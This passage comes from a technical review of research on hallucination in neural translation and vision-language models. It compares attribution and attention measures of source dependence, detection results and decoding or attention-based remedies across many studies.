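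In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the training tokens with plausible but wrong ones and then removed the loss at exactly those positions. This repaired none of the damage, because the wrong tokens were still part of the prefix for later predictions. Marking the same tokens as unreliable in the input repaired about 40% of it. Training methods that give less weight to doubtful tokens, such as the mutual-information method, also leave bad reference words in the prefix, whereas MSO removes them by skipping the entire sentence pair.

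## Measuring source and prefix contributions in translation models

If hallucinations come from over-reliance on the prefix, the source should contribute unusually little when a model hallucinates. Voita and colleagues tested this by attributing a share of each prediction to the source and the rest to the prefix. Their results supported the idea, but they did not examine hallucinations that a model produced on its own. Later studies of such hallucinations have produced conflicting results.

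### Layerwise relevance propagation

Voita and colleagues adapted layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from computer vision. It starts with the score that the model gives its top-ranked next token. It treats this score as a total of 1 and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input tokens. If neuron j has relevance R_j, each neuron i that feeds into it receives

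R(i←j) = v_ij × R_j, where the weights v_ij sum to 1 over all i

Each weight reflects how much neuron i contributed to the value of neuron j. Because the weights sum to 1, the total relevance stays constant. This is called the conservation rule. In an encoder-decoder model, part of the relevance passes into the encoder at every decoder layer and ends up on source tokens. The rest ends up on prefix tokens, so the source and prefix shares sum to 1 at every generation step.

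Suppose the top-ranked token after "We found" is "him", and two neurons contribute 6 and 4 to its score, so they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. The first neuron got 2 from the German word "ihn" and 1 from the prefix word "found", so its 0.6 splits into 0.4 and 0.2. The second got 1 from "ihn" and 3 from "found", so its 0.4 splits into 0.1 and 0.3. In total, the source and the prefix each account for 0.5 of the relevance.

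Many contributions in a real network are negative. Voita and colleagues count only the positive ones, because weighting both kinds equally produced patterns they found unreasonable. Their measure therefore ignores the effect of a source word that makes "him" less likely, although that word may affect the choice between "him" and another word as much as one that makes "him" more likely.

### ALTI+

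*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced another method, ALTI+. The output of an attention block is essentially a sum of vectors, one for each position it draws on, and ALTI+ gives more credit to vectors closer to the sum. Suppose the sum is (3, 1), made up of (2, 1) from the source and (1, 0) from the prefix. ALTI+ measures distance by adding up the absolute differences, so the source vector is 1 away from the sum and the prefix vector is 3 away. It subtracts each distance from the size of the sum, 3 + 1 = 4, which leaves 3 and 1, or shares of 75% and 25%. It then multiplies such shares along every path from an input token to the last decoder layer and adds up the products.

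LRP explains the score of one token, whereas ALTI+ explains the decoder's final vector, before the model turns it into token scores. ALTI+ therefore can't distinguish source information that favoured the chosen token from source information that didn't affect the choice. However, it takes less computation, and its cross-attention contributions matched human word alignments better than raw attention weights did, with an error rate of 38.8% compared with 47.7%.

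ALTI+ also helps explain why decoders often attend to the source's end-of-sentence marker, a pattern that earlier researchers had linked to hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more attention the marker receives, the more information the decoder takes from the prefix. Attending to the marker seems to let the decoder skip the source when the prefix is enough, for instance when completing a word it has already begun. Heavy attention to the marker is usually harmless. When Guerreiro and colleagues used it to flag possible hallucinations, almost all the flagged translations were correct.

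### How prefixes and training change the source's share

Voita and colleagues trained English-French models and averaged their measurements over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share declines gradually as the model generates the translation, then drops sharply when it predicts the end of the sentence.

Voita and colleagues then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share fell at every position, even when the random prefix was only one token long, and the remaining source contributions were spread widely over the source tokens. They concluded that the model easily slips into a hallucination mode. As with Wang and Sennrich's distractor test, however, even a good model might follow a prefix unrelated to the source. The experiment shows what happens once the output no longer follows the source, but it doesn't measure how often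 a model reaches that point by itself.

The source's relative contribution was higher when the prefixes were the model's own translations than when they were human references. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's translations are simpler than human ones. At least for ordinary translations, then, conditioning on its own output does not make the model rely less on the source.

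The training experiments are more informative because they change the model and keep the test the same. Voita and colleagues compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, which scores the model's own translations, and with word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens in the training text with random ones. With random prefixes, the source's share changed as follows:

- Minimum risk training raised it the most, and also concentrated it on the fewest source tokens.
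- Word dropout in the target sentences raised it.
- Word dropout in the source sentences lowered it.

A model relies less on whichever input was unreliable during training. Ordinary training always supplies a correct prefix, so the model does not learn to rely on it less. This supports Wang and Sennrich's view that exposure bias increases reliance on the prefix. However, Voita and colleagues did not count hallucinations in the models they studied, so the reduction that Wang and Sennrich observed after minimum risk training may have had a different cause.

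Voita and colleagues also trained models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. Models trained on more data generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. As a single model trained, the source's share of the contribution first fell, then rose, and finally changed only slightly. This fits the suggestion that models learn the patterns of the output language before they learn to translate, and it is better evidence than the single sentence from Koehn and Knowles.

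### Hallucinations provoked by a corrupted prefix

Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix of a German-English model. They counted the result as a hallucination if the translation scored at least 20 BLEU without the token and at most 3 with it. In these cases, the source's share of the contribution dropped, and they concluded that the model largely ignored the source.

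Unlike the random-prefix experiment, this one confirmed that the model went on to write a bad translation. But the researchers caused the failure by corrupting the prefix, so it is not surprising that the prefix then contributed more than the source. Hallucinations that start in other ways could show a different balance between the two.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that a multilingual model's source share was much lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data, than when it translated from those languages into English. They suggest the model treats a prefix in a poorly learned language much like a corrupted one, but they did not test this.

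### Hallucinations provoked by a corrupted source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, objected that Voita and colleagues had studied only "pseudo-hallucinations", because they had forced random prefixes on the model. Xu and colleagues instead corrupted the source and let an English-Chinese model generate its own prefix. They deleted random letters, capitalised random words or inserted a random token at the start of the sentence. They counted an output as a hallucination if the model had translated the original sentence reasonably well but the new output had almost nothing in common with that translation. In one example, a few missing letters turned a passage about Republicans Abroad and the value of each vote into a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

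Misspellings produced 623 pairs of normal and hallucinated translations, capitalisation produced 270, and insertions produced 1,307. Xu and colleagues applied the same version of LRP as Voita and colleagues and found that the source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations, by about 0.1, whereas over-reliance on the prefix would make it lower.

Two other patterns did distinguish the hallucinations. Their source contributions came from fewer tokens, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, with a difference in concentration of about 1.1 standard deviations. The contributions also changed less from one output token to the next, by 2.2 standard deviations for fluent hallucinations and 3.2 for repetitive ones.

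These patterns show how a model can draw heavily on the source and still not translate it. In a normal translation, the contributions move across the source as the model generates the sentence. If the same few tokens contribute in the same way at every step, they can't determine which word should come next. The source then makes up a large share of the total contribution but has little effect on which word the model chooses, as in the earlier example of "him" and "her".

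Xu and colleagues used these patterns to detect hallucinations in translations of uncorrupted text. They collected 408 English-Chinese translations of TED talks, 111 of them detached hallucinations, and 423 German-English translations of EU legislation, 189 of them detached. They measured performance by AUC, the probability (here in percent) that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation from the rest; guessing scores 50. A small classifier trained on the corrupted examples scored 96.5 for English-Chinese and 91.4 for German-English. Without information about how the contributions change from step to step, it scored 80.0 and 76.6. Removing the contributions of individual source tokens, which reflect concentration, hardly changed the AUC.

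The lack of change from step to step therefore seems to be a real feature of natural hallucinations, but the evidence for concentration is weaker. Xu and colleagues did not report the source's total share for these natural examples, so their evidence against a low source share comes only from corrupted English sentences.

### Natural hallucinations

The German-English dataset of Guerreiro and colleagues can be used for a test that doesn't alter the source or the prefix. They trained a translation model on two-thirds of a corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs, had it translate the rest and used ten detection methods to select suspicious translations. Professional translators annotated 3,415 of them and judged 60% to be correct.

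Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used ALTI+ to calculate the average source share of each translation. They counted 323 hallucinations in the dataset, while Guerreiro and colleagues reported 294. The table compares the source's share with two other ways to detect hallucinations. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability the model gave its own output tokens, and LaBSE is a separate multilingual model that compares the meanings of source and translation. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

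| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

A low source share detects full detachment very well, with more than twice the precision of log-probability and nearly the precision of LaBSE. It barely helps to detect hallucinations in general. To find 90% of them, the detector has to flag about two-thirds of the dataset, and only 12.5% of the flagged translations are hallucinations, compared with 9.5% of the whole dataset.

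Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging the source share over the whole output partly explains why partial detachment is harder to detect. If faithful tokens have a source share of 0.6 and detached ones 0.3, a fully detached translation averages 0.3, but one with 5 detached tokens out of 20 averages 0.525. Ordinary variation between sentences could easily hide the drop from 0.6 to 0.525. In the data, strongly detached hallucinations form two groups, one with source shares like those of fully detached output and another with shares like those of ordinary errors.

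The result for fully detached hallucinations also comes from few distinct cases. Guerreiro and colleagues count 118 such translations but only 44 different outputs, because the model gave the same output for several sources. Four of the 44 were exact copies of reference translations in the training data, and others contained long stretches that occur often there. The source share may therefore be low partly because some of these outputs are stock sentences, which a model can complete without much help from the source.

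Dale and colleagues also used the source's share to repair translations. They took 200 source sentences, 55% of which had originally led to a hallucination, and generated ten new translations of each using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They then chose the translation with the highest source share. According to human annotators, this cut the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3 and raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 49%. Choosing with a dedicated quality-estimation model reduced hallucinations by about as much. The comparison did not include a new translation picked at random, so some of the improvement may have come from retranslation alone. Guerreiro and colleagues had found that hallucinations often disappear when the model translates the sentence again.

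### Tests in more languages

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 18 translation directions, using Meta's multilingual model NLLB-200. Professional translators marked hallucinated and omitted words. Averaged over the directions, sequence log-probability was the most reliable internal measure for detecting hallucinated sentences, and the source's share did not improve on it. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference from their earlier result to that study's use of a single language pair. Unlike the earlier study, *HalOmi* also scored how well a detector ranks partial hallucinations, on which the source's share had already done poorly.

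Some English-Spanish examples illustrate the difficulty:

| Source | Problem in the Spanish translation | Source share |
|---|---|---|
| A remark about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | None | 0.64 |
| A date and time | The entire output, a sentence about a social security bill | 0.23 |
| "Bye," | The added word "amigo" | 0.58 |
| A sentence about Newt Gingrich | The added words "de Representantes" | 0.64 |

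The source's share exposes the fabricated sentence, but the translation with "de Representantes" has the same share as the correct one.

The results for individual directions are uncertain because the samples are small. According to *OTTAWA* (2024), a later study that uses the benchmark, each direction has 145 to 197 examples. Dale and colleagues report that at least 3% of the translations in every direction contain hallucinations, so a direction could have as few as about five hallucinated translations.

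The source's contribution detected individual hallucinated words better than log-probability did. Dale and colleagues also tried subtracting the log-probability that the same model gives a word when the source is empty. This difference estimates the mutual information discussed earlier, and it worked better than ordinary log-probability for languages with plenty of training data. Combining log-probabilities and contributions worked better still. These results favour the over-reliance account because they connect hallucinated words with weak use of the source. But the contribution method tends to flag words near the ends of sentences, where the source's share is low even in good translations. A fairer test would compare words at the same position.

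Comparisons between translation directions give mixed support to the idea that a low source contribution leads to hallucination. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, note that encoder-decoder models tend to draw more on the source when translating into English than out of it. If the idea is right, translations out of English should contain more hallucinations. In *HalOmi*, they did for languages with little training data, but the pattern reversed for languages with plenty. The comparison is rough because the two findings come from different models, and the source texts in *HalOmi* also differed between languages.

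### Why the studies disagree

Voita and colleagues found a lower source share under random prefixes, and Xu and colleagues found a higher one in hallucinations. Both used the same version of LRP, so the attribution method cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a random prefix makes the model start with an unrelated sentence, whereas a corrupted source lets it generate its own beginning. The corrupted words may also make the source's relevance unusually high, although the contributions shifted towards the beginning of the sentence even when the misspellings were elsewhere.

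The disagreement between Xu and colleagues and the 2022 study by Dale and colleagues has more possible explanations, because the 2022 study used ALTI+, natural hallucinations and German-English translation. The results from *HalOmi* suggest that the language pair matters. In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues also tested detectors on translations from an artificially perturbed model and concluded that such results probably do not carry over to natural hallucinations. This is a reason to give less weight to the perturbed examples used by Xu and colleagues and by Ferrando and colleagues.

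The severity of the hallucinations is a less promising explanation. Xu and colleagues selected outputs that had almost no overlap with the normal translation. Many of these outputs are probably fully detached from the source, and a low source share should have been easiest to see in those.

The length of the measured text may matter more. Xu and colleagues cut every output off after 15 tokens, while Dale and colleagues averaged over entire translations. Suppose the source's share falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over the first 15 tokens and then stays there. The average is 0.7 over 15 tokens but 0.6 over 30, although the model behaves identically. If detached translations tend to be longer than correct ones, their length could explain part of their low average share. Cutting off the output might also hide a drop that comes late in a hallucination. The length of the measured text does not explain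 the disagreement with Voita and colleagues, because random prefixes lowered the source's share from the beginning.

Applying LRP and ALTI+ to the same natural hallucinations, token by token, would separate some of these explanations. None of these studies did so.

### A low source share as a symptom

Even if a low source share reliably accompanies detached output, it may be a consequence of the detachment rather than its cause. In the earlier example of a fully detached translation, "The staff were very friendly and helpful," the German sentence is about the view from the rooms. Once the model has written "The staff were very friendly", that sentence doesn't help predict what comes next, and any competent model would have to rely on the prefix. The average source share would be low regardless of why the model began with "The staff". An encoder that failed to represent the German sentence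 could also have caused that beginning.

The most informative position is the one where the output first departs from the source, and averages over whole translations hide it. In many detached translations, this happens at the first word, where the measurement by Voita and colleagues cannot help because the source's share is always 100%, however badly the model uses the source. For errors that begin later, researchers could compare the source's share at the first wrong word with its share at the same position in correct translations. An unusually low share would be much stronger evidence that the prefix had caused the error.

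Guerreiro and colleagues note that their annotators judged whether a translation was detached from the source, which does not show whether the model ignored the source while translating.

### Translation with large language models

When a large language model translates, its prompt often contains example translations, which may contribute to the prediction alongside the source and the prefix. Zaranis and colleagues applied ALTI, the method that ALTI+ extends, to models with 7 billion parameters and five examples in the prompt. They used another language model to identify fully detached translations. For Tower, a model specialised for translation, a low source share detected these translations with an AUC of 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. For Llama 2, the general-purpose model Tower was built from, the AUC from English to Russian was 52.3, barely better than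 chance.

Zaranis and colleagues found that most of Tower's hallucinations were copies of an example translation in the prompt. In one case, the source contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example, whose translation the model had reproduced word for word. Tower made little use of the source here, but it relied on the example and not just on its own earlier output. Llama 2's hallucinations were usually not copies, and its source share did not help identify them.

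*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) includes a few Chinese-English examples that fit the original theory better. Its ALTI+ plots show hallucinated passages in which either particular prefix tokens contribute heavily or the source's contribution drops. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

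## Attention and source dependence in large language and vision-language models

Each layer of a decoder-only model runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head divides its weight between the source and the growing output, so more weight on the output leaves less for the source. Many vision-language models work the same way, converting the image into a series of vectors that they treat like tokens.

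If an attention head spread its attention evenly over a 600-token source and the output so far, the source would receive 97% of the weight after 20 output tokens and 67% after 300. Attention weights can therefore show a shift from source to output.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested whether this shift can reveal hallucinations when a model summarises an article or answers a question from a document. For each head and each generated token, they compare the average weight on a context token with the average weight on an output token:

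A(context) = total weight on the context / N

A(new) = total weight on the output so far / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

Here N is the number of context tokens and t is the position of the token being predicted. Suppose 400 context tokens receive 60% of a head's attention weight and 20 output tokens receive 40%. The average weights per token are 0.0015 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.07. If the head keeps the same 60-40 split until the output has 80 tokens, the ratio rises to 0.23. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 0.5 at every length. The ratio therefore partly reflects how late a token comes in the output.

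LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (2023) has 1,024 attention heads and so produces 1,024 ratios per token. Chuang and colleagues average each ratio over a passage and use the averages in a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the passage is faithful. To create the training labels, GPT-4o marked hallucinated passages in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers. In a check on 70 summaries, 97% of its judgments agreed with those of human annotators.

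The table gives the AUC of this classifier and of one trained on the hidden states from the model's 28th layer. The first two rows use passages with known boundaries, while the last two use fixed windows of eight tokens, which is more realistic because nobody knows in advance where a hallucination starts.

| Detector | Answers | Summaries | Trained on answers, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on answers |
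|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, known passages | 91.2 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Hidden states, known passages | 91.4 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Lookback ratios, windows | 87.1 | 85.3 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, windows | 97.3 | 95.2 | 57.7 | 58.8 |

The ratios transfer between tasks about as well as hidden states do on known passages, and better on windows, but an AUC of 66 is not much above the 50 expected from guessing.

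Chuang and colleagues also applied the classifier to the 13-billion-parameter version of the model without retraining it. They used linear regression to convert the larger model's 1,600 ratios into estimates of the smaller model's 1,024. On known passages, the AUC was 73.5 when the classifier was trained on answers and tested on summaries, and 78.2 when the tasks were swapped. A classifier trained on the larger model scored 84.0 and 84.3.

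The classifier can also guide generation. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one the classifier scores highest, and repeats the process. On 1,000 BBC articles, this raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. Choosing among continuations with the hidden-state classifiers instead left the share of correct summaries at 47.5% to 48.9%, so sampling several continuations was not enough to improve the summaries.

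Like a low source share in translation, low attention to the source may be only a by-product of hallucination. Guided generation would work equally well in that case, because it selects among continuations without changing the attention weights. In one summary, the unguided model added a figure of $100 million that is not in the article. Once the model had begun a phrase that needed such a figure, attending to the article could not have supplied one.

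The learned weights also conflict with a simple over-reliance account, in which attention to the output is harmful. For many heads, more such attention predicts a more faithful passage. In the transfer from answers to summaries, a detector built from the 100 heads with the most negative weights had an AUC of 74.4, close to the 75.4 for the 100 most positive. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the text consistent with itself. The signs of the weights should be interpreted with some caution, because in a regression with many correlated inputs, one head's weight may correct for another's.

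### Contributions in translation by language models

*Paying More Attention to Source Context*, published in 2024, measures contributions in LLaMA-2 translations with a variant of ALTI+. The variant credits each input position by how far its vector extends in the direction of the sum, rather than by how close it is to the sum. In the earlier two-vector example, this lowers the source's share from 75% to 70%. The paper then normalises the shares in each layer and combines them across layers.

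Their main example is a Chinese sentence that means "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry". The model wrote, "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The word "Sorry" contributed heavily to almost every later token, while the corresponding source words contributed little. The example illustrates over-reliance well, because a chat model has probably learned to follow "Sorry" with a stock refusal.

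It is harder to tell how common such cases are. The researchers built a test set by selecting about 1,000 sentences with a low source contribution for each translation direction. The average source contribution on this set is 0.79, compared with 0.84 on two ordinary test sets, but the selection guarantees a difference.

They tried three remedies on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

- Reweighted attention increases the attention scores around the source token that contributes most. As written, the formula multiplies each score by a number above one before the softmax, so it strengthens positive scores but makes negative ones more negative.
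- Contrastive decoding penalises tokens that are probable without the source.
- Target-constrained tuning trains the model on each translation twice, once with some of the prefix tokens masked, and penalises differences between the two predictions.

Annotators classified translations of 100 sentences whose original translations had matched the source especially poorly in meaning:

| Method | Hallucinated | Other error | Correct |
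|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Reweighted attention | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Contrastive decoding | 26% | 20% | 54% |
| Ordinary tuning on translations | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| Target-constrained tuning | 9% | 15% | 76% |

The benefit is probably smaller than these figures indicate. The researchers chose sentences on which the original model had done badly, so almost any change would have produced some better translations. They also counted omissions and added material as hallucinations. Only 28 of the original translations were detached from the source in meaning, and reweighted attention reduced that number to 11.

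Reweighted attention raised BLEU by an average of 2.1 points on the full test set and by 0.1 to 0.5 points on ordinary test sets. When only a small set of parameters was trained, target-constrained tuning gained 0.9 points over ordinary tuning. R-Drop, which penalises differences between the predictions of two passes with different parts of the network switched off, gained 0.55 points without masking the prefix. More than half of the gain from target-constrained tuning may therefore come from making predictions more stable, regardless of what the model relies on.

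### Predictions with and without the image

Attention and contribution scores describe the inside of the network. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measured source dependence directly by removing the image and recording how much the next-token distribution changes. Their prompt dependency measure is a distance between the two distributions, usually the Hellinger distance:

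H(p, q) = √[½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, where p_i is the probability of token i with the image and q_i is its probability without it. The distance is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the distributions have no token in common. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "toaster" and "fridge". If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the image and 0.2 and 0.8 without it, the distance is 0.54. If the probability of "butter" after "Peanut" is 0.99 with the image and 0.97 without it, and one other token has the remaining probability, the distance is 0.05.

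In LLaVA's captions for COCO photographs, the average distance fell as the caption grew. Mentions of objects that were not in the picture were rare near the beginning and more frequent later. Favero and colleagues describe a strong correlation between the two trends, but any two quantities that change with position will correlate. They also acknowledge that low dependence on the image is normal for words such as "butter".

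Their model of the decline uses the two-term identity from the argument about the decoder. They assume that the image's mutual information with the next token has a weight γ = exp(−λt), which shrinks with the position t at a rate set by λ. Solving for the prediction at full weight gives

log p* = log p(with image) + [(1 − γ)/γ] × [log p(with image) − log p(without image)]

before rescaling. At γ = 0.8 the correction adds a quarter of the difference between the two log-probabilities, and at γ = 0.5 it adds all of it. Favero and colleagues skip the correction when the model is already confident, so as not to penalise obvious words. Generating captions this way reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects by 25% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

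In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in dependence and compared several remedies on newer models. Favero and colleagues' correction reduced the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 17.0% to 12.8% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, and from 8.0% to 7.3% in Qwen2-VL. But the share rose from 8.9% to 9.8% in LLaVA-NeXT, so a correction based only on position evidently does not suit every model.

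Anand and colleagues also introduced a second measure, which removes the image and all but the least attended words of the prompt and caption. The resulting change in the prediction does not shrink as the caption grows, and they conclude that later tokens depend mainly on text. But a competent writer's next word also depends on the important words already written, so the result does not show that the dependence is excessive.

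The decoding method CRoPS subtracts the predictions of two impaired versions of a model from the model's own predictions. One version lacks the most attended parts of the image, and the other lacks both the entire image and the most attended words. CRoPS reduced the share of captions with a false object from 57.0% to 39.5% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The reductions were smaller in two newer models that hallucinated less to begin with, from 37.4% to 33.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 33.2% to 26.9% in Qwen2-VL. The share of real objects mentioned changed little.

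### Hallucinations late in long outputs

The best evidence that false objects become more common later in a caption comes from comparing captions of different lengths. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 400 images with limits of 64 and 128 tokens. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 10.7% at the shorter limit to 17.9% at the longer one. The model always chose the most probable token, so each longer caption begins with the shorter one. If object mentions are spread evenly over the words, about 28% of the mentions in the added text were false.

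Long summaries can show a similar pattern. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into single facts and used an entailment model to score how well the article supports each one. The table gives the scores for each fifth of the summary, averaged over the eight article lengths.

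| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

A decline towards the end is therefore not inevitable. Llama 3.1 gave the last sentence of the summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, whereas Mistral gave all three similar amounts. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that attention to generated text promotes hallucination, but two models can differ in many other ways.

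They also checked whether the decline is a natural feature of summaries. For news articles, human-written summaries scored lower in the middle but recovered towards the end, while Llama 3.1's scores fell below 0.6. The scoring method may still exaggerate the decline because it compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time. A closing sentence that combines several parts of the article can therefore score poorly even if the article supports it.

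Summarising the article in chunks and merging the results raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. AdaCAD, a decoding method that strengthens the influence of the source, improved the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64. This is some evidence against the idea that the late errors occur because the model underweights the source. However, such methods amplify the difference between predictions made with and without the source, so they have little effect where that difference is small.

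### Is the declining dependence a fault?

Even a model that retained all the information in the image would depend on the image less as the caption grew, because the caption would contain more and more of what the image shows. Favero and colleagues accept that this decline is harmless if the text already contains all the relevant information. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* likewise describes the falling source contribution in translation as "anticipated".

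The model may also run out of things it can recognise. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and two other models from 2023. They cropped images to the central third, which left fewer objects to describe, and hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions. Hallucinations also appeared earlier when they added two true sentences about the image to the prompt and asked for other details. Over-reliance on text could also explain this second result, because the added sentences lengthen the text that competes with the image. Cropping adds no text, so it is better evidence that the model guesses when it has little left to report.

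Zheng and colleagues also gave each model five different prompts for the same image. About 70% of the hallucinated objects they counted appeared in the captions for at least two of the prompts. If the errors depended on the exact wording of the earlier text, they should have varied more. But all five captions describe the same scene, so the earlier text could still lead to the same errors. For example, a model may add an oven after mentioning a kitchen, even if each caption describes the kitchen differently.

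These studies explain why average dependence on the source would fall even without a fault, but they do not rule out excessive reliance on the prefix at particular words. As in translation, detecting it would require comparing words at the same position, in this case hallucinated objects with real ones.

### Changing attention

Interventions can test whether attention affects hallucination. In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) identify overdependence on the previously generated token as one of three faulty attention patterns. Their method weakens attention to nearby text and strengthens attention to important parts of the image. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) intervenes on attention to both image and text and concludes that attention allocation is a causal mechanism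 for controlling hallucinations. However, this doesn't establish that faulty attention causes the hallucinations in the first place, because more attention to the image could compensate for an error that began elsewhere, such as a poor image encoding.

More attention to the image is not always better, either. In Anand and colleagues' comparison, ClearSight, another method that adjusts attention, reduced the share of Qwen2-VL captions with a false object from 33.2% to 13.5%. But the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 68.1% to 38.2%, and the share of mentioned objects that were false rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.7%. *See Only When Needed* (2026) proposes intervening only when the context calls for visual information.

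Sandhu and colleagues trained only 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 attention heads to prefer human captions to the model's own hallucinated ones. To choose them, they looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped around hallucinated objects, switched off these candidates one at a time, and kept those with the largest effect on the probability of hallucinated words. On 200 images, 10% of the captions produced after training contained a false object, compared with 40% after the same training on randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

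Much of the improvement came from shorter captions, which resulted from training on brief human captions. With an additional penalty on object words when the selected heads paid little attention to the image, the share of captions with a false object fell from 37.0% to 23.0% on 400 images, but average length also fell from 61 words to 30. A fairer comparison uses captions of similar length. The altered model averaged 44 words under the 128-token limit, and 9.2% of the objects it mentioned were false. The original model averaged 50 words under the 64-token limit, with 10.7% false. The penalty alone did not shorten captions, and it lowered the share of false objects only from 15.6% to 14.1%, which is not statistically significant.

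Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, provide stronger causal evidence, but for misleading questions instead of the model's own output. A question might ask about a bicycle when the picture shows a motorcycle. For each head, they replaced its output with the output from a neutral version of the question, and measured the change in

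log p(answer implied by the question) − log p(correct answer)

The head was driving the hallucination if the replacement lowers this difference, and counteracting it if the replacement raises the difference. The driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total effect as the counteracting ones, and their effect was spread over more heads.

Switching off the driving heads while the model answered reduced hallucinations in all five models:

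| Model | Unaltered | Driving heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% |

Switching off the same number of random heads had little effect, while switching off the resisting heads increased hallucinations. Text can therefore override an image through identifiable heads, even in models from 2025. However, most hallucinations remained in four of the five models, and nobody has shown that the same heads make a model follow errors in its own caption.

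How much attention a head gives the image may matter less than how that attention affects the prediction. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, split each attention head's output into an image part and a text part, and estimate how the log-probability of the current token would change without each. Suppose the token is "fork" and its log-probability is −1.0. Without the head's image part it would be −0.7, and without the text part −1.9. The image part lowers the log-probability by 0.3 and the text part raises it by 0.9. The head could therefore give most of its attention to the image and still make the model more likely to mention a fork that is not there.

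Cheng and colleagues weaken the text part in attention heads where the text and image parts conflict and text has more influence. They leave the image part unchanged. This reduced hallucination-related errors on five benchmarks. The text part includes the user's instructions as well as the model's own output, so the improvement cannot be attributed solely to weaker reliance on previously generated tokens.

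## Decoding methods that subtract the prefix-only prediction

Researchers can also test the over-reliance account by reducing the influence of the prefix-only prediction during decoding. At each step, the model predicts the next token with and without the source, and the decoding method lowers the scores of tokens that were already probable without it. The trained model stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the adjusted scores. If hallucinations occur because the prefix-only prediction has too much influence, subtracting part of it should remove them and leave faithful output largely unharmed.

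### The subtraction rule

For a source x, a prefix h and a candidate token y, the general rule is

score(y) = log p(y | x, h) − λ log p(y | h)

where λ sets the strength of the subtraction. By the earlier two-term identity, this equals (1 − λ) log p(y | h) + pmi(y; x | h). At λ = 1, only the mutual information remains. If a model gives the mutual information a weight of a, where a is less than 1, then λ = 1 − a restores the correct ranking of the tokens.

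Suppose an article describes a company based in Leeds relocating a warehouse, and the summary so far reads "The company, based in". The table gives invented probabilities for three candidate tokens, and their scores at three values of λ. Other tokens share the remaining probability.

| Token | With source | Prefix only | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
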